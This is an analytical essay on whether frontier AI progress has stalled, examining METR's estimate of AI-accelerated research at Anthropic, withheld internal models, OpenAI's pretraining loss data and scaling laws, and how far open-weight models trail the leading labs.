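METR's judgement is somewhat more credible because it went against METR's starting expectations. METR explains that a marked acceleration would have been surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress has depended on growing computing power. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Most of the METR staff on the project still came to believe that the speedup was roughly twofold, although some disagreement remained.

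They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though compute could still have been growing no faster than before. They tentatively estimate that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and that other causes were more important in late 2025. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at roughly 1.2 times the old rate.

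Employees reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Even if the answer of 12 were accurate, it would be compatible with METR's estimate. If AI did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the total time would fall by about half.

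### Why does the ratio fall to 1.4?

The ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Those developers may have sped up less than Anthropic, or Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later change. METR lists a low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. OpenAI set most of the public records in the later part of that period, so a baseline that includes its models could well be steeper.

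These explanations imply very different rates of progress today. Suppose Anthropic went from gaining 13.6 points a year to gaining 26. If the field is now also gaining 26 points a year, a ratio of 1.4 means it was gaining about 18.5 before. The frontier would then be moving as fast as METR's main estimate suggests, but the speedup from the earlier rate would be smaller. If the field had instead been gaining 13.6 points a year, it would now be gaining about 19, and much of the acceleration would be specific to Anthropic. The true numbers may lie between these two cases.

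METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, so METR had no comparable access to OpenAI's and Google's unreleased models. A calculation across developers therefore combines Anthropic's most capable internal models with its competitors' most capable public ones. Including models like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI built during this period and then shelved, could raise the 1.4 figure, while adding more of competitors' old models could lower it.

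### How much of the difference comes from hidden models?

On the public index, progress has followed a roughly straight line since September 2024, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1, or a little more if GPT-6 Astra's estimated score is right. Anthropic's ratio is 1.9. Models that outsiders can't use may not explain the whole gap.

Judging by Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7, which left out the newest unreleased models, those models would explain only 0.2 of the 0.9 gap between the public ratio and METR's, or a little over a fifth. Including other developers removes another 0.5, leaving about 0.2 for everything else, including the choice of benchmarks. This accounting is crude because the effects overlap and the confidence interval is much wider than any of these differences, but it suggests that the choice of index and developers matters more than the newest models.

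If METR otherwise used the same method as Anthropic, the rise in the ratio from 1.7 to 1.9 means at least one of the new models probably scored above Anthropic's recent line. Models exactly on that line would have left the ratio unchanged.

The hidden share is larger if it includes Mythos Preview. Anthropic placed that model 5.8 AECI points above the company's old trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later to ordinary customers, was 1.0 above it. The gap between the two models was worth about four months of progress at the old rate. Someone who followed only Anthropic's ordinary products that spring would have seen no acceleration, so restricting Mythos Preview did conceal faster progress. That lasted until June, when customers got Fable 5, a newer Mythos-class model, for most kinds of work. Some of Mythos Preview's lead may also have come from its larger size, which would bring a one-time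 gain instead of a faster trend.

The earlier formula for release lags shows how much hiding the full gap would require. If internal progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate while customers saw the old rate, then

1 = 1.9 × (1 − L′)

and L′, the monthly growth in the lag, is about 0.47 months. Over the year from October 2025, Anthropic's release lag would have had to grow by 5.7 months. Model 2 had waited more than three months by early November, but Anthropic had put other new models on sale in the meantime. Lag growth of nearly six months therefore looks implausible. For customers to see 1.7 while internal progress ran at 1.9, the lag would have had to grow by only about 1.3 months, which is easy to believe.

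The choice of plotting dates could create a difference of the same size with no change in the models or the lag. Suppose a chart shows released models at their launch dates and unreleased ones at the end of training. A model that finishes training in October 2026 and would normally launch six weeks later appears 12 months after the break instead of 13.5. This makes the line to that model 12.5% steeper, close to the increase of about 12% from 1.7 to 1.9. A fit through many models would change less, and using the same kind of date for every model would remove the problem. But without the dates and scores, outsiders can't rule out that part of the increase comes from how the models were dated.

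Customers should eventually be able to check the result. If Anthropic's internal progress is now twice as fast and its release lag stays constant, the models it sells will start to improve twice as fast a few months later.

### Checkable tasks at one company

Anthropic's index consists mainly of tasks with easily verified answers, which are also the tasks where reinforcement learning works best. Models may therefore be improving faster on the index than at work where people disagree about what a good result looks like. METR limits its estimate to well-defined tasks and is less sure how well it applies to broader ones. The earlier OpenAI data gives some reason to expect a smaller effect on broader tasks, since success on real research tasks grew much more slowly than benchmark scores implied.

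The headline estimate could also be too low. METR notes that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in practical effects, that some of the growth rates it examined had recently increased again, and that more automation of research could speed up progress further. These factors would make the internal frontier rise even faster than the headline estimate, so they would not help explain a plateau.

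Anthropic is also an unusual case. METR heard that Anthropic's research is accelerating mainly because employees use AI as an assistant, and a company that makes particularly good coding models may benefit more than its competitors. OpenAI twice paused some training that summer and autumn. A doubling at Anthropic is therefore little evidence of how fast unreleased models were improving at OpenAI, Google or other companies. It does show that a doubling was possible with the methods and computing power of 2026.

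### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether important findings depended on it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi. METR reported seeing no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next 12 months. This is one of the most relevant findings on whether there is a technical limit, but outsiders can't check the analysis behind it. METR was not confident in the finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

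thezvi thinks METR was implying that the public evidence is merely the part it was free to show and that the full case is stronger. METR did base its conclusions on the full evidence, so that is a reasonable reading. But METR also warns that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Reading the full version might leave a sceptic still unconvinced.

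Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. His agreement adds little independent support, since METR was working from his company's data. He also promised, in remarks reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the company would release a report within weeks. It would include the company's own analysis of the speed of progress and of where Anthropic stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out thresholds for dangerous capabilities. That report would be most useful if it gave separate scores for models on sale and unreleased models.

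Anthropic's interests could bias the evidence in either direction. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of fast progress. But its chief executive had just called for a slower pace, and evidence of a large acceleration could mean that the company had passed one of its own safety thresholds.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that the public versions understated how much AI was accelerating research. In May, METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated research, partly because the argument overlooked a substantial speedup before AI fully takes over the research. In November, METR reviewed the August report and the models that existed on 15 July. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed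 Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's view that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

In these reports, Anthropic seems to have understated what its unreleased models can do, perhaps through caution or weak analysis. A modest public statement from a developer is therefore not good evidence that its internal progress has slowed.

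### Mathematical results from unreleased models

Redaction conceals less in published mathematics, because other mathematicians can read the proof. A published proof can show that someone using an unreleased model obtained a new result. But long proofs take time to check, and the most spectacular claims of 2026 need the most checking.

The largest of these claims concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers, equals zero. It has been open for more than 150 years. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios on 24 November that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira had described Anthropic's August announcement only as a new result on the zeta function, which can fall far short of proving the hypothesis. The two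 accounts may refer to different work, or the Axios report may have overstated the result.

A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be among the most important results in modern mathematics, and a brief mention in a news article is too little evidence that one exists. Until specialists confirm the claimed proof, it should count for very little in estimates of how strong Anthropic's unreleased models are.

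OpenAI's results are easier to assess because the company has published so many of them. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes this check is very unlikely to contain a reasoning error, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem the paper claims. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without such a proof could contain errors. OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof still needed independent review.

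If most of the Lean proofs hold up, they would be good evidence that OpenAI had a system capable of original mathematics, and they would count against a general technical limit. They would be weaker evidence that the unreleased model was much better than the public one, because OpenAI may have given it far more computing power than a customer could buy, or run it on thousands of problems and published only the successes. A fair comparison would give both models the same problems and count the failures too.

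Even that comparison would cover a field that suits current training methods unusually well, since a computer can grade a formal proof. The mathematical results are not a good independent check on METR's estimate because both concern tasks with verifiable answers, and models could improve quickly on these while improving slowly at everything else.

### What employees told Axios

Mills based her November report on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. These sources described unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that were far more powerful than anything the companies had put on sale. Many employees reportedly no longer believed such models could be released safely.

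The number of sources makes it unlikely that the whole account came from one disgruntled employee. But the account gives no score or date for "far more powerful", so the phrase could mean the few months' difference that release lags normally produce, or a much larger one. Employees who fear the new models may also have been more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter.

The companies' replies were more definite about release plans. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work. Like a halt in training, that delay would hold back internal models as well as public releases.

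Some people inside and outside the companies have discussed going further and keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Customers would get access through products for particular fields, such as science or business software. If both companies did this and their public general-purpose models stopped improving, the public frontier would plateau unless another developer released a better model. In November this was still a proposal, and OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the Axios report appeared.

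## Has frontier training itself met a technical limit?

If Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in 2026 as before, its training was still working. METR also found no clear near-term bottleneck. But one stage of training can stall while another makes up for it. This seems to have happened at OpenAI, whose pretraining improved little between 2023 and late 2025 even though its products got much better. Its pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026.

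### What ten times the computing power buys

During pretraining, a model processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Loss falls in a regular way as developers add data and computing power. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that this let companies roughly forecast a model's performance and invest huge sums with some confidence about the result. A common form of this *scaling law* is

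L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. E is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Even an ideal model can't always predict whether a programmer will name a variable "total" or "sum". A sets the size of the avoidable loss, and α sets how quickly that loss shrinks as C grows. Researchers estimate A and α from smaller training runs.

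With illustrative values of 0.15 for α and 0.6 for E, a model with a loss of 0.91 has an avoidable loss of 0.31. Ten times the computing power multiplies the avoidable loss by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, which reduces it to 0.22 and the total loss to 0.82. Another tenfold increase reduces the total to 0.76, and a third reduces it to 0.71. The three improvements are 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05, and the last requires a thousand times the original computing power.

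A slowing decline in loss is therefore normal. Pretraining would have met a technical limit if large runs did clearly worse than the curve predicts, if loss were so close to E that little remained to gain, or if nobody could supply the next tenfold increase.

Better methods can replace some computing power. A method that reaches the same loss with a quarter of the computation has the same effect as four times as many chips. But the scaling law predicts only loss, and nobody has a comparable formula for how much better a model with a loss of 0.76 will be at law or biology than one with a loss of 0.82.

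### Orion and the missing Claude 3.5 Opus

In late 2024, reports suggested that larger pretraining runs no longer produced worthwhile gains. Caputo writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly disappointed with their latest large models, and that some researchers who had long promoted scaling now predicted its end.

OpenAI was disappointed with a model code-named Orion. *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, an article in The Decoder based on reporting by The Information, describes Orion as the intended successor to GPT-4o. Its gains were too small, so OpenAI released it in early 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o and soon received little attention. In June 2025, OpenAI reportedly still had no model in development that it considered good enough to call GPT-5.

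Lee (2025), in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that*, saw GPT-4.5 as demonstrating both the power and the limits of pretraining. The ECI supports both points. GPT-4.5 is about 12 points below GPT-5, which puts it near 138, and about 12 points above GPT-4, a substantial gain. But o1, which OpenAI made by applying reinforcement learning to the smaller GPT-4o, had already reached 142.7 in December 2024, before GPT-4.5 went on sale.

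Anthropic's case is less clear. The company released the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It had planned to release a version of Opus, then its largest model size, later that year, but never did. Outsiders argued over three explanations.

Some thought the model was weak. If it had been much better than Sonnet, Anthropic could have offered it to enthusiasts for about $200 a month, and the fact that it didn't suggested that few would have paid. Others thought the model was too expensive to serve. A large model ties up many chips for each answer, and chips that could run such models much more cheaply were due in 2025, so a company might sensibly have waited even if its model was good. A third possibility was that Anthropic kept the model in-house and distilled it into smaller ones.

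All three could be true of the same model. A modest improvement may not justify a very high price per answer, but the model could still be useful for training other models. This combination is fairly plausible because OpenAI released a large model, GPT-4.5, and customers showed little interest in it. If Claude 3.5 Opus was about as good as GPT-4.5, releasing it in early 2025 wouldn't have changed the public record, which o1 already held. Releasing it in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models, would have raised the record by about eight points. The comparison with GPT-4.5 is a guess, because nobody outside Anthropic has published a measurement of Claude 3.5 Opus.

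The disappointments seemed to confirm older predictions. Bill Gates had forecast a plateau in autumn 2023, and The Decoder names Gary Marcus, Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun among those who argued that language models of the current design were reaching their limits. The best ECI score has risen by more than 36 points since Gates's forecast, so these predictions have held up poorly for AI models in general. But the idea of a plateau roughly described pretraining at OpenAI for more than two years.

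### What OpenAI's loss figures show

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, gives the pretraining results of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released them partly to argue for pacing development through common limits based on such figures. OpenAI measured each model's *log-perplexity*, another name for loss, on the same piece of the company's code, which it keeps out of the training data.

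If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss can be converted into the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token. (This is the geometric mean, e^(−L).)

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | At least 45% |
| Model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 47% |

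These changes look small compared with the difference in ability between the first ChatGPT and a system that does original mathematics because they are averages. Most tokens in a program are easy, and every model predicts them well, so much of the improvement must come from the few that require understanding what the program does.

The fall in loss was very uneven. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis published by METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and less than a year at the new one.

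Even the slow rate of 0.022 a year overstates the improvement after GPT-4. Over the three and a quarter years from the launch of ChatGPT to February 2026, it adds up to only 0.07, less than the 0.08 step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the thezvi newsletter, similarly sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. On this reading, the larger GPT-4.5 was the exception, and improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and amounted to a huge leap by GPT-6.2.

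Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 Pro, the best public ECI score rose by almost 29 points. OpenAI set most of the records in the second half of that period with models whose pretraining was hardly better than GPT-4's, so most of their advantage must have come from post-training. Pretraining at OpenAI therefore plateaued, but customers who used its best models would not have noticed.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.5 suggests how much post-training can add. By Mowshowitz's reading, their pretraining scores are similar, yet GPT-5.5 is about 20 points higher on the ECI. Post-training may not explain the whole gap, because OpenAI built the models more than a year apart and GPT-5.5 may differ in other ways that log-perplexity doesn't capture.

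In 2026, loss began to fall seven times as fast, but growth in the best ECI score rose only from about 14 points a year to roughly 17 between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, if Astra's estimated score of 168 is right. Better pretraining may take time to turn into better products, or the ECI may be insensitive to the improvements it brings.

OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased internal model, which Mowshowitz places clearly ahead of GPT-6.2. OpenAI had therefore done better pretraining than customers could benefit from. But the scores are for *base models*, which have not been through post-training, so the internal model's low loss doesn't show that OpenAI had a finished product to withhold.

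### Method, data or choice?

According to The Information's sources, OpenAI's pretraining stalled for so long because changes that worked in small models did not carry over to large ones and because the company was running short of high-quality web text.

A failure of method is plausible. Developers test ideas on small models because large runs are expensive, but an idea that helps at one scale may not help at another. If several such ideas went into Orion, OpenAI could have used a great deal of computing power before finding out that they didn't work at that scale.

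By the available estimate, the amount of text was not yet limiting frontier training in early 2025. Caputo cites a figure of around 300 trillion tokens for the world's stock of text, about 20 times the 15 trillion or so that leading models seemed to train on at the time. The computation in a training run is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, so if both grow together, 20 times the text is enough for 400 times the computing power. However, much of the remaining text may have been too repetitive or badly written to help.

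OpenAI also had a better use for its effort in reasoning models. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made the company confident it could scale up their training. GPT-4 had come out only a few months earlier. OpenAI based both o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, so it was getting large gains from an existing base model while the next, larger one was disappointing.

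GPT-4.5 suggests that pretraining appears to stall on the chart partly because OpenAI could not improve it at a price customers would pay. If Mowshowitz is right about GPT-4.5's score, OpenAI could already match GPT-5.5's loss in early 2025, more than a year before GPT-5.5 came out. But GPT-4.5 was too slow and expensive for most uses, and the company went back to cheaper base models for its main products.

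The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a footnote in which OpenAI attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to AI doing the research. If this is right, money and better methods ended the slow period, so its cause was not a permanent limit. A lack of suitable text could still have been part of the cause, since some of that research may have gone into using text more efficiently or generating more of it.

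Microsoft's experience points the same way, though less certainly. On 15 October 2026 the company announced that it had pretrained MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 80 billion for each token. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that the run took 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told employees the same day that the company had a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the computing power. He was presumably talking about MAI-Base-2.

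GPT-5.6 Sol's base model is code-named Spud. thezvi's review *GPT-5.5* uses the same name for the new base model OpenAI introduced in April, so Suleyman was comparing Microsoft's newest model with one at least six months old. His claim rests on private tests by Microsoft, which wants to depend less on OpenAI. But if it is even partly right, pretraining methods were still improving fast in 2026, and a company that had never led the field could find the improvements.

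### Could the chart be misleading?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI and computing power, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible. Several measurement problems could produce that shape, and they would distort different parts of the chart.

One is a change of tokenizer, the scheme that splits text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 language models on the same text and found that differences in tokenization could shift perplexity by up to 21.6%. An increase of that size adds about 0.20 to the loss, as much as the whole fall from GPT-3.5 to the recent models. The 21.6% is a maximum across model families, so the effect within one company is probably much smaller, but it could still matter.

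OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, roughly doubling the number of different tokens. A tokenizer with more tokens can usually cover the same text in fewer, longer pieces, and each piece is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's test code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. A GPT-4o loss of about 0.91 would then be an improvement of roughly 0.05 that the chart doesn't show.

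Correcting for this by adding 0.05 to the 0.07 in Cotra and Denain's fit would raise the rate in the early, slow period to about 0.037 a year and reduce the acceleration from seven times to about four. Mowshowitz mentions the concern that OpenAI may not have made such a correction.

The tokenizer explains much less about the years after GPT-4o. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* found in 2025 that all of OpenAI's models since GPT-4o used the same tokenizer, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the documentation for its open-weight models, confirms this for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Another new tokenizer in 2026 could have produced a false improvement, but only by splitting code into shorter pieces. To lower the loss from 0.88 to 0.76 without any real progress, it would have to use about 16% more tokens for the same code. That would make answers slower and more expensive, so OpenAI would have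 had little reason to do it.

OpenAI admits that the test set is small, but random error alone is unlikely to explain the 2026 improvement. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, a test of just 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √10,000, or 0.015. At a rate of 0.156 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.12 between February and GPT-6.2's launch in November, eight times the standard error. Tokens from the same file are not independent, which makes the true error larger, but all the models were tested on the same code, which makes comparisons between them more reliable.

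A bigger limitation is that the test consists of one company's code. AI companies have focused heavily on programming, and a model trained on more code will predict code better even if it improves little at anything else. This could explain some of the 2026 acceleration. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same 13 scores for ordinary prose.

At least OpenAI doesn't seem to have chosen the test to make its 2026 results look good. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the company was already judging GPT-4.5 by its loss on internal code, because public benchmarks too often turn up in training data. Using the same test for years has a drawback, though, because researchers will tend to keep whatever changes lower the loss on it.

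Shorter release lags in 2026 would also make progress look faster, because Cotra and Denain's chart places models at their release dates. But even if the lag shrank by four months within a year, the slope would be only 50% steeper, far short of a factor of seven.

The flat stretch may thus have been somewhat less flat than the chart shows, and the recent improvement somewhat less steep. But several of these errors would have to occur together, all in the same direction, to remove the contrast between the two.

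The chart can't show whether other developers went through the same thing. Comparable figures from other companies are not available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that METR's unredacted report contains such figures for Anthropic, but says he has no private information. Even published scores would not be directly comparable, a point that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to Suleyman. A month earlier, he had claimed that Microsoft's base model was stronger than OpenAI's. The two statements are compatible if Microsoft ran both models on the same test.

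Even without a common test, trends within each company would help explain OpenAI's slow period. If Anthropic's and Google's losses also stayed flat from 2023 to 2025, the likely cause was a shared technical obstacle. If their losses kept falling, the cause was probably OpenAI's own decisions.

### How close is the floor?

Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows E, the part of the loss that no model can remove. According to Mint, he expects progress in perplexity to appear to slow as models approach this floor, while smaller gains in perplexity bring larger leaps in intelligence. He may be right, but the claim makes perplexity harder to use as evidence of a plateau, because a flat perplexity curve could mean either that pretraining had stopped working or that models were learning the last and most valuable things they could learn.

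The next improvement Pachocki discusses is to a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where he expects new abilities but does not know which. How hard that is to reach depends greatly on the floor, E. The table uses the scaling law with α at 0.15, as before, and three illustrative values of E. It counts better methods as additional computing power.

| Assumed floor E | Increase in computing power from 0.91 to 0.76 | Further increase from 0.76 to 0.70 |
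|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 21 times | 6 times |
| 0.60 | 82 times | 23 times |
| 0.65 | 310 times | 190 times |

Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would be much easier than the progress OpenAI has made since GPT-4 if the floor is 0.50, but would need almost two hundred times as much computing power again if the floor is 0.65. At the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, the reduction would take less than five months, but loss can't keep falling at a constant rate for long under a law of diminishing returns.

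### Chips, electricity and text

Microsoft's run used 16,000 chips for 38 days. If each chip needed about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the run drew about 32 megawatts. Ten times the computation in the same time would take 160,000 chips and 320 megawatts, which a large data centre can supply. A hundred times would take 1.6 million chips and 3.2 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors.

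Companies can reduce the number of chips and the power they need at once by training for longer. The hundredfold run needs 400,000 chips and 0.8 gigawatts if it is spread over 152 days. More efficient chips and methods would reduce both figures further. But developers also need those chips to serve customers and run experiments, so a developer could reach a practical limit on training well before the world ran out of chips.

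Text becomes a constraint at a similar scale. If text and model size grow together, each tenfold increase in computing power requires about 3.2 times as much text. Starting from the 15 trillion tokens of early 2025, two tenfold increases would require 150 trillion tokens. A third would require about 470 trillion, well over the estimated stock. Developers can repeat good text, add images and video, or train on material generated by other models. Synthetic material works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check it. It may help less in subjects without clear right answers.

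Caputo uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the best that pretraining can achieve under such constraints. Past that point, companies have to improve models in other ways. Reinforcement learning has been the most productive of these, but it may be approaching limits too.

Reinforcement learning's rapid progress may come partly from starting with little computing power. If a developer initially spends 1% as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, it can increase that amount a hundredfold before the two are equal. After that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the developer's total computing power unless pretraining gets less. A period of very fast improvement could end this way even if no method has failed.

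Longer tasks also make training more expensive. A ten-hour task ties up chips for sixty times as long as a ten-minute task and may still yield only a pass or fail grade. Developers can grade intermediate steps, but someone has to decide what counts as a good one. This is difficult in open-ended research, where OpenAI's models have improved much more slowly than benchmarks would suggest.

A model can also lose some of its gains from reinforcement learning when a company turns it into a product. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's o3 lost some of its ability when the company adapted it for chat, and that the public version did worse on an ARC-AGI puzzle test than the internal one. OpenAI hadn't set out to restrict the model, but a gap like this between internal and public scores can look like withholding even when the cause is technical.

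Pachocki expects AI itself to push back some of these limits. He writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year before an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76 brought a rush of important results. He thinks something similar could happen in deep learning research as soon as 2027, because researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. But new pretraining methods are harder to verify than proofs. As Orion showed, a promising idea may need a very expensive training run before anyone knows whether it works.

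## Do trailing and open-weight developers overtake a withheld frontier?

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's pretraining tests, but rival developers can try to build better models than the ones it sells. If the leading developers are withholding stronger models, rivals should overtake their latest public releases, whereas a technical limit should leave rivals clustered just below them. This comparison works only if the rivals are close behind the leaders and aren't simply copying them.

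The best-studied followers are open-weight developers, and most of the leading ones are Chinese: Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek. Trailing developers that keep their weights private may be closer to the frontier. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April, reached a level that the leaders had first passed 62 days earlier. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 was five months behind by the same measure. Both scores have wide margins of error, but a company like Meta could well end a plateau before any open-weight developer did.

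### How far behind are open-weight models?

For its four-month estimate, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and finds the last date on which the record-holder was not significantly better. It refits the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counts the open model as level if it beats the older record-holder in at least 5% of the refits. This rule is lenient, and the average lag rises to six months if the open model has to score higher outright. The average gap is 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

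The lenient rule is unreliable during a plateau. If the leading score stopped rising and a follower stalled one point below it, the measured lag could fall to zero, just as it would if the follower had overtaken the leader. The stricter rule would distinguish these cases, although a one-point difference is well within the margin of error.

In the comparison of 17 benchmarks described earlier, open-weight models' lag is nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones, probably because their developers train towards the public questions. Testers also often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and some hosts serve the models badly, which may explain part of the difference.

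For hacking, the main evidence is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from June did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also has models attack simulated corporate networks, including one attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had never led the field. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

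A snapshot of the Artificial Analysis index from 17 June gives the shortest lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 after 3.4 months. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, so GLM-5.2 was still nine points behind the best model.

| Test | When an open model counts as level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Not significantly worse than an older record-holder | 4 months |
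| ECI, same period (Epoch AI) | Higher score than the older record-holder | 6 months |
| Public benchmarks among the 17 | Crosses the same score | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks among the 17 | Crosses the same score | 8–10 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Similar success rate | 4–5 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | Gets about as far | Nearly 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 (yaroslavvb) | Reaches the same score | 3.4 months |

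The lags tend to be longer on private tests and long tasks, which are probably closer to real work. They also depend on when they are measured. AISI compares models by release date, when a follower is closest to the leaders, while Epoch AI's average includes the weeks when the leaders have improved but no better open model has come out. AISI's lags would probably be somewhat longer under Epoch AI's method.

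The sources disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four months in 2026, while AISI's range fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models catch the first closed model of each era in half the time they needed in the era before. They took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the current era of AI agents. But the 4.8-month figure depends on starting the current era with Claude Opus 4.5. Open models needed six months to pass GPT-5.2, which did better on the paper's own tests.

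All these studies measure how far followers trail the models that leaders have released. If leaders begin to withhold their best models, the measured lag can fall even if followers haven't sped up. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

### What happened when the leaders stood still?

Followers had more than a year to catch up with GPT-4, since the ECI record barely moved between March 2023 and April 2024, but open-weight developers didn't manage it. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, no open model passed even the older GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. These developers were too far behind for their failure to be much evidence of a technical limit. Someone applying the follower test mechanically would have inferred one near GPT-4's level, and OpenAI's first reasoning models disproved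 that within months.

Cloutier and colleagues give another reason for the flat record, writing that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4. A company that puts its effort into price and speed can therefore leave the public frontier flat for a while without withholding a finished model or reaching a technical limit.

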